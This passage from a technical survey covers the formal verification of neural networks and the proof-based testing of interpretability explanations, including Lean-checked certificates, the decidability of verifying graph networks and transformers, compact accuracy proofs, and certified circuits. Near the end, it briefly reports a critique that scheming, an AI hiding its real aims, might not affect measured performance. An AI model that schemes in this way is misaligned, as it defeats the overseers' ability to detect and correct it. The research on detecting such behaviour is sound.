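
The first reading defines what the network means mathematically, the second models how it runs, and the other two supply bounds for proofs. (This network happens to involve no rounding after the input, because one of the two numbers it adds is always zero.)

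An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can still do the difficult search. It outputs its bounds and slopes as a certificate, and a checker in Lean recalculates each step on the shared graph. As with Marabou's proofs, the user doesn't need to trust the verifier.

George and colleagues have proved several parts of this system in Lean:

- Interval bounds are sound for a core set of operations.
- Translating a network into the graph preserves its meaning, for a restricted class of programs without training steps.
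- Backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients for training, gives the correct derivatives over the real numbers for supported operations.
- TorchLean's bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic agrees with calculating in real numbers and then rounding, provided that no result overflows or is undefined.

Other parts remain outside the proofs:

- **GPU kernels.** These are the programs that do the fast calculations on a graphics processor. TorchLean can call them, but nobody has proved that they compute what the graph specifies. For example, Lean contains a proof that FlashAttention, a fast method for a central operation in transformers, is equivalent to the ordinary method. The proof compares two mathematical definitions and does not cover the GPU code.
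- **The hardware's arithmetic.** A user who wants a guarantee about a deployed network has to fix details such as the rounding mode and the order of addition, then prove or test that the machine matches the 32-bit model.
- **Imported files.** A Python script converts ONNX networks and VNN-LIB specifications for Lean, so a mistake there could still change the network or the claim.

TorchLean therefore doesn't remove the gap between proof and deployment, but it makes the remaining assumptions explicit.

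TorchLean's demonstrations are small. On a classifier with a single linear layer and 8-by-8 images of digits, the checker certified 318 of 360 test images. On 30 robustness queries about larger digit networks, interval bounds proved none and CROWN proved six. An external run of α-CROWN proved 13, but these don't count as TorchLean results until Lean has checked the certificates. For the 30 queries, the checker itself used ordinary 64-bit floats, whose behavior can't be proved in Lean's core, so the results provide little evidence about rounding on a deployed machine.

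Using the bit-level model instead is very slow. In one test, a step in the search for a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with exact 32-bit behaviour.

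## Translating between networks and logical formulas

The formulas in a verification query list a network's arithmetic step by step, so they are no easier to understand than the weights. Some networks can also be translated into a formula about the input that is true of exactly the inputs the network accepts. The clearest results of this kind concern graph neural networks. Verifying ReLU networks such as the ACAS Xu networks, which always have five inputs, is NP-complete, but a graph can have any number of vertices, and for some graph neural networks no algorithm can answer every query.

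### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of vertices and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives every vertex a list of numbers, its features. At the start these are 0s and 1s that record the vertex's colours, which stand for labels such as "carbon". Each layer then recalculates the features of every vertex v:

```
new(v) = activation( C · old(v)
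                   + A · (sum of old(u) over the neighbours u of v)
                   + R · (sum of old(u) over all vertices u)
                   + b )
```

The weights C, A and R and the constants b are the same for every vertex, so one network can process graphs of any size. If the edges have a direction, the network can use separate weights for the vertices that v's edges point to (its out-neighbours) and the vertices whose edges point to v (its in-neighbours). Many networks leave out the global readout, which is the sum over all vertices. The network accepts v if v's first feature after the last layer is at least 1/2.

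The translation depends heavily on the activation function. The truncated ReLU (TrReLU) turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### From network to formula

*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) proves that every graph neural network with truncated ReLUs and rational weights has an equivalent formula in a logic that counts neighbours. A basic statement in this logic compares a weighted sum of vertex counts with a whole number.

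Take a network with one layer and one output feature. Let r be the number of red out-neighbours of a vertex and b the number of blue ones. The network computes

```
y = TrReLU(r − b − 1)
```

Since r − b is a whole number, y is 1 if r − b is 2 or more, and 0 otherwise. So the network accepts a vertex exactly when its red out-neighbours outnumber its blue ones by at least 2, and the formula is r − b ≥ 2.

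Suppose the specification is "every accepted vertex has a blue out-neighbour". A violation is a vertex that satisfies

```
r − b ≥ 2   and   b = 0
```

A vertex whose only edges go to two red vertices makes both parts of the formula true. This small graph therefore satisfies the formula, which refutes the specification. Running the network on the graph confirms this, since TrReLU(2 − 0 − 1) = 1.

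If the specification is instead "every accepted vertex has at least two red out-neighbours", a violation would need r ≤ 1 and r − b ≥ 2, so b would have to be negative. This is impossible because b counts blue vertices, and the argument holds for graphs of every size.

The translation is harder with more layers because the neighbours' features can be fractions. Benedikt and colleagues solve this by showing that truncation leaves only finitely many possible values. If all the weights in the first layer are multiples of 1/3, any weighted sum of 0s and 1s is also a multiple of 1/3. After truncation, only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 remain, no matter how many neighbours a vertex has. The same argument works for the next layer with a smaller fraction. Each value can therefore have its own formula, such as "this vertex's feature is 2/3", built from the previous layer's formulas. The formula for the whole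 network is the disjunction ("or") of the formulas for final values of at least 1/2.

The argument fails if the weights are not rational. With a weight of √2 for out-neighbours and −1 for in-neighbours, infinitely many values between 0 and 1 can occur. Even with rational weights, the list of values can be exponentially longer than the description of the network. For example, a weight of 1/1,000,000 takes only a few digits to write but allows 1,000,001 values from 0 to 1.

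### From formula to network

Benedikt and colleagues also translate in the other direction, and this construction is short. Each part of the formula gets its own unit, which is 1 if that part is true at the vertex and 0 if it is false:

```
not p                      TrReLU(1 − p)
p and q                    TrReLU(p + q − 1)
weighted count ≥ d         TrReLU(weighted count − d + 1)
```

The violation formula above becomes a network with four units:

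```
u1 = TrReLU(r − b − 1)      red exceeds blue by at least 2
u2 = TrReLU(b)              there is a blue out-neighbour
u3 = TrReLU(1 − u2)         there is no blue out-neighbour
u4 = TrReLU(u1 + u3 − 1)    both u1 and u3
```

For r = 2 and b = 0, the units have values 1, 0, 1 and 1, so this network accepts the vertex. It contains the original network as u1. If the negated specification belongs to the same logic, a verifier can always combine it with the network in this way. The verifier then only has to decide whether a given network accepts at least one vertex of some graph.

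### Which networks have a decision procedure

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Decidable problems can still take a great deal of time or memory to solve. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only polynomial memory, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder because even checking a witness can take exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

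The table gives Benedikt and colleagues' results on the question of whether a network accepts any vertex. "One direction" means the network sums features over out-neighbours but not in-neighbours.

| Activation | Neighbours only, one direction | Neighbours only, both directions | With global readout, one direction | With global readout, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | open | undecidable |
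| Others that are constant beyond some point on each side | decidable | decidable | open | undecidable |
| ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Without global readout, the output of an L-layer network at a vertex depends only on the part of the graph within L steps of that vertex. If the network accepts some vertex, it also accepts the root of some tree of depth at most L. For truncated ReLUs, a solver can check such a tree branch by branch without storing all of it, so polynomial memory is enough. For a fixed number of layers, the problem is only NP-complete.

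An ordinary ReLU breaks this because it can pass on a count of any size, which lets the network multiply. Suppose v has four out-neighbours, three of them red, and those four have no other in-neighbours:

1. In the first layer, v counts its red out-neighbours and gets 3.
2. In the second layer, each of the four out-neighbours adds up the values of its in-neighbours. The only one is v, so each gets 3.
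3. In the third layer, v adds up the values of its out-neighbours and gets 4 × 3 = 12.

The network can check whether the product, here 12, equals a chosen number a by computing ReLU(12 − a) and ReLU(a − 12), which are both 0 only if a = 12. With truncated ReLUs, which cap values at 1, v's first value would be 1 whether it had three red out-neighbours or three hundred, so the network could not recover the product.

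A ReLU network can combine multiplications and additions to check whether the counts in a graph solve a system of polynomial equations. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a method for deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists. A complete verifier for these networks would be such a method, so it cannot exist.

Global readout in both directions makes the problem undecidable even with truncated ReLUs, because the graph's edges can encode multiplication. The construction divides some of the vertices into groups A, B and C. It requires every vertex in B to have edges to exactly |C| vertices in A, and every vertex in A to have an edge from exactly one vertex in B. Counting the edges from B to A in two ways gives |A| = |B| × |C|. The network only has to compare counts, without storing the product.

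A program that checks every finite graph in turn will eventually find a violation if there is one. But because the problem is undecidable, no proof format has a checkable certificate for every true specification. If one did, a program could decide the problem by alternating between searching for a violation and searching for a certificate, since one of the two searches would always succeed.

*Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation Is NEXPTIME-Hard* (Sälzer, 2026) reports two further restrictions that make the problem decidable again. The first, for networks that use truncated ReLUs, is to keep the sums over neighbours and the sums over all vertices in separate layers. The second is to limit how many neighbours a vertex can have. The problem is then decidable even if the initial features are arbitrary fractions instead of 0s and 1s, but Sälzer proves that it is NEXPTIME-hard,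 even with at most three neighbours per vertex.

The idea for the proof came from GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI. The proof stores a list of symbols in a single fraction. In decimal notation, 0.314 can stand for the list 3, 1, 4. Adding 7 to the front gives (0.314 + 7)/10 = 0.7314, and removing it gives 10 × 0.7314 − 7 = 0.314. This lets a vertex store two complete snapshots of a computer's memory, one from the start of a stretch of computation and one from the end. Its two children in a tree store the snapshots for the two halves of that stretch, and the halving continues down to single steps. Each vertex checks that its children's halves fit together and passes any error up towards the root. A tree with p levels below the root can describe 2^p steps, so deciding whether there is a graph whose root the network accepts can be as hard as deciding whether an exponentially long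 computation succeeds.

### Low-precision graph networks

Quantizing a network removes the unbounded counts, because its numbers then have only a few bits, often eight, and even an ordinary ReLU has a largest possible output. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) found that converting trained graph networks to 8-bit weights usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so results about quantized networks matter in practice.

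The logic can express a network's arithmetic directly, without a separate formula for every value, so the translation takes only polynomial time. It can also express specifications such as "every power plant that the network labels essential has at least three substations". Deciding whether a quantized network accepts any vertex is PSPACE-complete without global readout and NEXPTIME-complete with it. Global readout adds little computation when running a network, but it makes every vertex depend on the whole graph, so a verifier can no longer check a tree one branch at a time.

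Chernobrovkin and colleagues also settle part of the open case in the table above. For truncated ReLUs with global readout in one direction, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete if all the numbers are integers.

If the verifier only has to consider graphs with up to N vertices, the problem falls to NP-complete, provided that the cost is measured against N itself. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for this case, which turns the network into a C program and gives it to ESBMC, one of the software verifiers from the floating-point experiments. They timed it on a tiny test network with three layers, and on a trained network with one layer:

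| Vertices | Possible sets of edges | Test network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 s | 17 s |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 s | 5,421 s |
| 3 | 512 | 0.85 s | – |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 s | – |
| 5 | 34 million | 10 s | – |
| 6 | 69 billion | 33 s | – |

On the test network, the running time grows far more slowly than the number of graphs, so the solver avoids most of the cases. On the trained network, adding a second vertex increases the running time from 17 seconds to an hour and a half. Chernobrovkin and colleagues present the prototype as a baseline, and a specialized verifier would probably be much faster. But useful graphs often have thousands of vertices, and a result for graphs with two vertices doesn't prove anything about larger ones.

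The theory also assumes that the network adds up the values of a node's neighbours in a fixed order, sorted by size. As the previous section showed, real software may use another order, which can change the result with floating-point numbers.

### Transformer encoders

Texts, like graphs, have no fixed size. A transformer encoder reads a sequence of symbols and repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each position, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from other positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one sequence. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a value, one would search for an accepted message that breaks this rule.

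The problem is undecidable for the encoders that theorists usually study, which calculate with unlimited precision, receive information about each symbol's position, and can give all their attention to the highest-scoring positions. The proof turns a tile-matching puzzle, which no algorithm can solve in general, into a question about an encoder. The problem remains undecidable even if precision is limited to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

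The problem becomes decidable when the number of bits is fixed. Sälzer and colleagues show that it is in NEXPTIME if the position information repeats periodically, as it often does in practice. They also prove that it is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-precision encoders that can use any kind of position information. Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable. It is then NP-complete if input size is measured by the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured by the number of digits in the limit, which is seven for a limit of 1,000,000 symbols.

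Encoders used in practice have fixed precision and limited input length, so undecidability does not apply to them directly. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation verification requires. None of these results rules out a sound but incomplete verifier.

### When a network is a model of a theory

When we build a network from a formula, we choose what each unit means. Training does not specify these meanings, so we need a way to interpret a trained network's units as statements before we can ask whether it has learned a theory.

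Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez have proposed a general framework for this, called semantic encoding. It starts with a knowledge base, which is a set of formulas the network is supposed to represent, and a map from the network's states to interpretations of the formulas' symbols. For a feed-forward network, a state is the list of its units' values on some input. Under a given map, the network is a model of the knowledge base if every state it can reach corresponds to an interpretation that makes all the formulas true. One can also require that every such interpretation correspond to some reachable state, because otherwise a network that represents a much stronger theory would also count as a model.

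The absolute-value network, with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and y = h1 + h2, gives a small example. Let P mean "the input is positive" and N "the input is negative". The knowledge base contains one formula, "not both P and N". The map makes P true when h1 is above 0, and N true when h2 is above 0:

| Input | h1 | h2 | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | positive | 0 | true | false |
| x < 0 | 0 | positive | false | true |
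| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false |

These are exactly the three interpretations in which the formula is true, so the network passes in both directions. A state with h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 would break the rule, but no input produces it. Once the map is fixed, proving that this state is unreachable is an ordinary verification query about hidden units.

### The triviality objection

However, nothing so far limits the choice of map. For example, a knowledge base about cars might contain only the formula "if B, then L", where B means "the driver is braking" and L means "the brake lights are on". This formula is also true in exactly three interpretations: B and L both true, L alone true, and both false. If we assign these to the three rows of the table, in that order, the absolute-value network passes the same test for this formula, although the network has nothing to do with cars.

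The trick works for any knowledge base with a finite, nonzero number of models, because the network has infinitely many states to distribute among them. Without the converse requirement, it is even easier because every state can map to the same model. So if any map is allowed, we learn almost nothing about a network from knowing that it encodes a theory.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton (a simple kind of abstract machine), given a suitable map from physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers replied that an object runs a program only if it would also have behaved correctly with other inputs and from other starting states.

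One possible restriction is that the map must be simple, because an elaborate map could do the reasoning instead of the network. One check is to try maps of the same complexity on a network with random weights. If they work equally well there, their success on the trained network isn't evidence that it has learned the theory. But simplicity alone doesn't exclude the brake-light map, in which B is true when h1 is above 0 and L is true when y is above 0.

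Giving the symbols meanings that don't depend on the network helps more. Anyone can check whether x is positive and compare the result with h1. The brake-light map can't be checked this way because the network's input contains no information about a car. In a large network, researchers may have to search for a map, but they can choose it using one set of inputs and test it on another.

We can also require the units to have the right effects. Suppose x is 0.8 and we set h1 to 0 by hand. If the rest of the network uses h1 as the signal that the input is positive, it should now behave as if the input were not positive, and y does fall from 0.8 to 0, the output for x = 0. Researchers use interventions like this to test proposed circuits in transformers.

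The networks that Benedikt and colleagues build from formulas meet all these requirements. Each part of the formula has its own unit, the unit means the same thing on every graph, and changing its value has the effect that follows from the formula. In the four-unit network above, setting u2 to 1 turns u3 and then u4 to 0, just as adding a blue out-neighbour would remove the violation. For a trained network, someone has to find a map and then show that it meets the requirements.

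## Small transformers proved accurate from an explanation of their weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work backwards from a trained network's weights to an algorithm that people can understand. They usually support this explanation with examples and interventions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, in which a good explanation should let someone prove how accurate the network is with far less computation than trying every input would take.

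The main networks that Gross and colleagues trained read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the result with each proof. The 151 networks, trained from different random starting weights, had an average accuracy of 0.9992.

### How the networks find the largest number

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, reduced to one layer with a single attention head and no ReLUs. Each network looks up a list of 32 values for each of the four numbers and adds a list that depends on the number's position. At the last position, the attention head scores each of the four positions, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from the four positions. The network adds this sum to the values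 already at the last position and uses the result to compute a score for each of the 64 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score.

Most of these steps are matrix products, so one can multiply the matrices together and get three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns. Each describes one path through the network:

- s(q, t) is the attention score that number t gets when the last number is q (the QK circuit).
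- c(t, a) is how much attending to t raises the score of answer a (the OV circuit).
- d(q, a) is how much the last number q raises the score of answer a without any attention (the direct path).

Leaving out the small effects of position, the network computes

```
weight of t   =  exp(s(q, t)) / (sum of exp(s(q, t′)) over the four numbers t′)
score of a    =  (sum over the four numbers t of  weight of t × c(t, a))  +  d(q, a)
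```

Gross and colleagues studied the tables of one network and found that the head attends to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in t and hardly depends on q. The number 40 therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of 39. On average, a number in the copying table raises its own answer by about 21.7 more than it raises the others. Numbers below about 7 don't always follow this pattern, but only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the positions have little effect. Measurements on the other networks fit the same explanation.

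For the input 40, 12, 39, 7, the head gives 40 a weight of about 0.77 and 39 about 0.23, with almost nothing left for the others. Using the average figures, answer 40 leads answer 39 by about 12. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the weight on 40 falls to 0.53 and the lead shrinks to about 1.5. Entries in the direct table have an average size of about 2.5, so this "negligible" part of the network could decide the answer for this input.

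### From an explanation to a bound on accuracy

A proof in this style consists of a program C, which reads a network's weights and outputs a number, and a theorem about C:

```
for all weights w:   C(w)  ≤  accuracy of the network with weights w
```

People prove the theorem once, and running C on a particular network completes the proof for that network, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations C performs. The explanation guides the design of C, but C does not rely on it being true. C uses worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves open. A wrong explanation leads to a low bound but never a false one. The test also excludes arbitrary maps like the brake-light map, because they would not reduce the number of operations C performs.

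The simplest program runs the network on every input. It needs no explanation of the weights and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2^47 operations, and each additional number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64.

A second program uses the separation into three paths and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The earlier input 40, 12, 39, 7 shows why that can be enough. Whether 40 beats a given wrong answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term per number. The sum for 40, 12, 39, 7 is the average of the sums for 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 39, 39, 7, so if the network gets both of those inputs right, it gets the mixed one right too. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The program also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers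 and counts an input as wrong if any of the related simpler inputs fails. This lowers the bound to 0.9531, but the proof takes only 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than brute force.

To run in less than cubic time, C can no longer examine three numbers together, so it handles the tables separately and combines their worst cases. For example, it finds the most harm that any last number could do through the direct path and assumes that much harm every time. It also groups numbers well below the largest and assumes the most harmful copying among them.

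Adding the worst cases of two terms can give too low a bound, because the two may not be able to occur together. Suppose the lead is f + g, where f is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while g is within 1 of 0 in case A and within 1 of 10 in case B. The lead is never below 9, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it takes f from case B and g from case A. Gross and colleagues avoid this by first moving the average of g in each case into f. The first part is then 10 in both cases and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

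The table shows averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives the number of free parameters that someone would still need to measure to describe a network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions were true.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
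| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct tables simplified | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2^22 | 0.0000034 | 2^13 |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, of which 100 were sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The simplified tables in the last two rows saved no operations on networks of this size. Gross and colleagues also didn't find a good shortcut for the copying table. They knew that it copies, but not how its matrices combine to do so.

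### Compounding structureless errors

The attention table is almost a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of t. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the leftover is small if C replaces the table with the pattern.

But the table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes a lot of computation. A program could do less work by replacing each matrix with its main pattern and bounding each leftover separately. These leftovers are also small, but when C computes the error bound for the worst way they could combine, that bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

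As a rough calculation, suppose one step adds up 32 leftover terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the sum typically has a size of about 0.6. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the size is 3.2, about 5.7 times as large. If this happens in three successive multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical one.

Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. The leftovers look like noise, so they have no pattern that a short proof could use to show that they don't line up. Multiplying everything out shows that they don't, but it makes the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the leftovers don't line up.

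This limits what an explanation of the parts can prove about the whole. In Hoare's rule of composition, the statement proved about one step is exactly the assumption required for the next. Here the available statement, "the leftover is small", is true of each matrix but too weak once the matrices are combined. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an interpretation should consist of two maps that must agree, one for the network's structure and one for its meaning. Explanations of trained networks usually agree only approximately, and small disagreements in the parts can allow a large one in the whole.

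### Two explanations of the same networks

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. One example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs to predict the result of combining two elements, and have published conflicting explanations of how the networks do it.

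*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compares an earlier explanation with its own. In the earlier explanation, a unit typically detects whether the combined rearrangement moves a particular object to a particular place. In the new one, units track how a rearrangement permutes a fixed, symmetrical set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The new explanation also specifies how the units' weights fit together.

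The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower bound on the lead of the right answer in the idealized network.
3. Find an upper bound on how far the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Under the new explanation, the symmetry makes the idealized network's lead the same for every pair, so a single run is enough for step 2. On one example network, the provable accuracy was 100% with the new explanation and 0% with the earlier one. The right answer also had a lead under the earlier explanation, but the possible reduction was much larger than that lead.

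Across 100 perfectly accurate networks, the earlier explanation never yielded an accuracy bound above 0%. The new one yielded a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks. Its average was only 50.4% because the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks deviated from the explanation. In some, for example, the units covered only part of the required set of combinations. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%.

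Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions that the earlier researchers had used to support their explanation, this time on a network for which it could not be true. The results again favored the explanation. A tight bound is stronger evidence than these interventions, because a badly wrong explanation can't produce one. A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, since whoever wrote the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

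Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs promising for a similar reason: they reward several qualities of a good explanation, while most other methods don't account for some of these, such as simplicity. The proof saved little computation here, though, taking 0.75 seconds on average compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

### Features of language models

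Someone had to design each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to build one from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe the values in many layers of a language model with one short list of active features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error of this description layer by layer:

```
error after layer l  ≤  K × (error after layer l − 1)  +  new error at layer l
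```

Here K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If each of 12 layers introduces a new error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.12 when K is 1 and at most 41 when K is 2. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves the general formula for such chains in Lean. But when Andric applied it to language models, he measured each layer's error on a set of recorded prompts, so the results are not guarantees for other inputs.

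Much of the new error at a layer comes from interactions between features. A ReLU's response to two features together generally differs from the sum of its responses to each, so a proof that treats features separately has to allow for the difference. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to an average unit. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description. Even so, the proof gives a useful bound for only a single layer, not for the whole language model.

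Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to check feature descriptions directly. Many interpretations of language models rely on a replacement network that imitates one layer, or part of one, with more readable features. Ladner and Althoff bounded the largest difference between the original values and the replacement's when words in a sentence could be swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2, both the bound and the differences found by an attack grew towards the later layers, so the growth is not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one replacement with a penalty on the verifier's bounds reduced the bound by about 90%.

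Only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence provably stayed among the strongest when synonyms were allowed. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff also had to construct the set of possible values at each layer from sample sentences, because verifiers can't yet carry such a set through the whole model. Their results therefore describe separate layers and don't combine into a proof about all of GPT-2.

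### Circuits with guarantees

Another kind of explanation identifies a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces a behaviour by itself. Researchers usually test the explanation by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region of inputs. Starting with the full network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if the verifier proves that the outputs stay within the tolerance. The table compares this with the same search using samples instead of proofs. "Robust" means the circuit's output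 stays within the tolerance of the network's throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

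The circuits found by proof are all robust and only slightly larger. Finding them takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second, even on these small vision networks.

A search that removes components one at a time may also stop too early. Suppose a circuit has three components that compute x2, x1 and x1, and its output is their exclusive-or (1 if an odd number of them are 1). The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing any single component changes the output, but removing both copies of x1 leaves a correct circuit with one component. Hadad and colleagues show when the one-at-a-time search avoids this problem, and give a slower method that can find the smallest circuit.

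Parts of a language model that share a label can also differ in how often their behavior is provably stable under small input changes. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both heads on 60 prompts. On the unaltered prompts, one head attended to the expected word in all 60 and the other in 36. Under small changes to the input values, the first head's target was still provably stable on all 60 prompts, but the second's was on only one.

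Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for exact circuits for two tasks in a language model the size of GPT-2. One task was to close a quotation with the correct mark, single or double, and the other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each circuit was selected on one set of prompts and tested on new ones. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512, but it included all 144 attention heads. A sparse circuit for quotation marks was wrong on one of 512. The two tasks require the same steps with different symbols, so the difference in results seems to come from how this particular model learned them.

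Somani then built a circuit that could be verified. He removed the normalization steps from the language model, replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs, and retrained only the parts that read out the programs' results. One of these heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit for quotation marks has three connections. On 1,280 listed prompts, a verifier using exact arithmetic confirmed that

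- the circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference program
- changes to irrelevant text don't affect the choice
- every connection is necessary for some prompts
- the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final internal values.

The whole check took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on all the prompts would also establish the first property, but the last property covers infinitely many cases. Somani knows of an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof also doesn't explain how the language model originally closed quotations. Before Somani installed the programs, switching off both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right, so another route through the language model could have produced most of them. Somani argues that researchers must build the object they can verify.

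### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues also suggest handling structureless errors without assuming the worst case. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a kind of heuristic argument that treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the 32 leftover terms above, such an argument would estimate a sum near 0, with a typical error of about 0.6, instead of allowing for a worst case of 3.2. Unlike a sound bound, this estimate can be wrong, and finding a new relationship between the terms can raise or lower it.

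For example, we can calculate the mean and variance of the absolute-value network's output without running the network on any input. Let x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then h1 and h2 each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the mean of y = h1 + h2 is 0.798. If we treat h1 and h2 as independent, the variance of y is 0.682. But one of them is always zero, so their covariance is −0.159. Adding twice this value gives the exact variance, 0.363.

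Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to larger networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Starting from the input distribution, they calculate means and covariances for each layer in turn, adding higher-order relationships if more accuracy is needed. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the method beat random sampling at a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also prove that for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The advantage is larger for rare events, which sampling seldom encounters.

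However, these networks have random weights, and the theorem is about the average error over such weights. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, and the method gets worse with depth faster than sampling does. Training creates the kind of structure that a presumption of independence leaves out until someone finds it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that also funded the work by Gross and colleagues. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the group refocused on outperforming random sampling. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the principle as the idea that one should be able to estimate anything from the network's structure at least as well as by sampling.

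Critics doubt that such explanations would cover the most important behaviour. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, may not affect measured performance. An explanation would then have to include scheming while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance either. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier.

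Evidence about trained networks is still limited to very small ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks and published as a challenge. According to 4o4-ai's summary, the largest network the center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

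## Neural networks that serve as proofs for controllers and circuits

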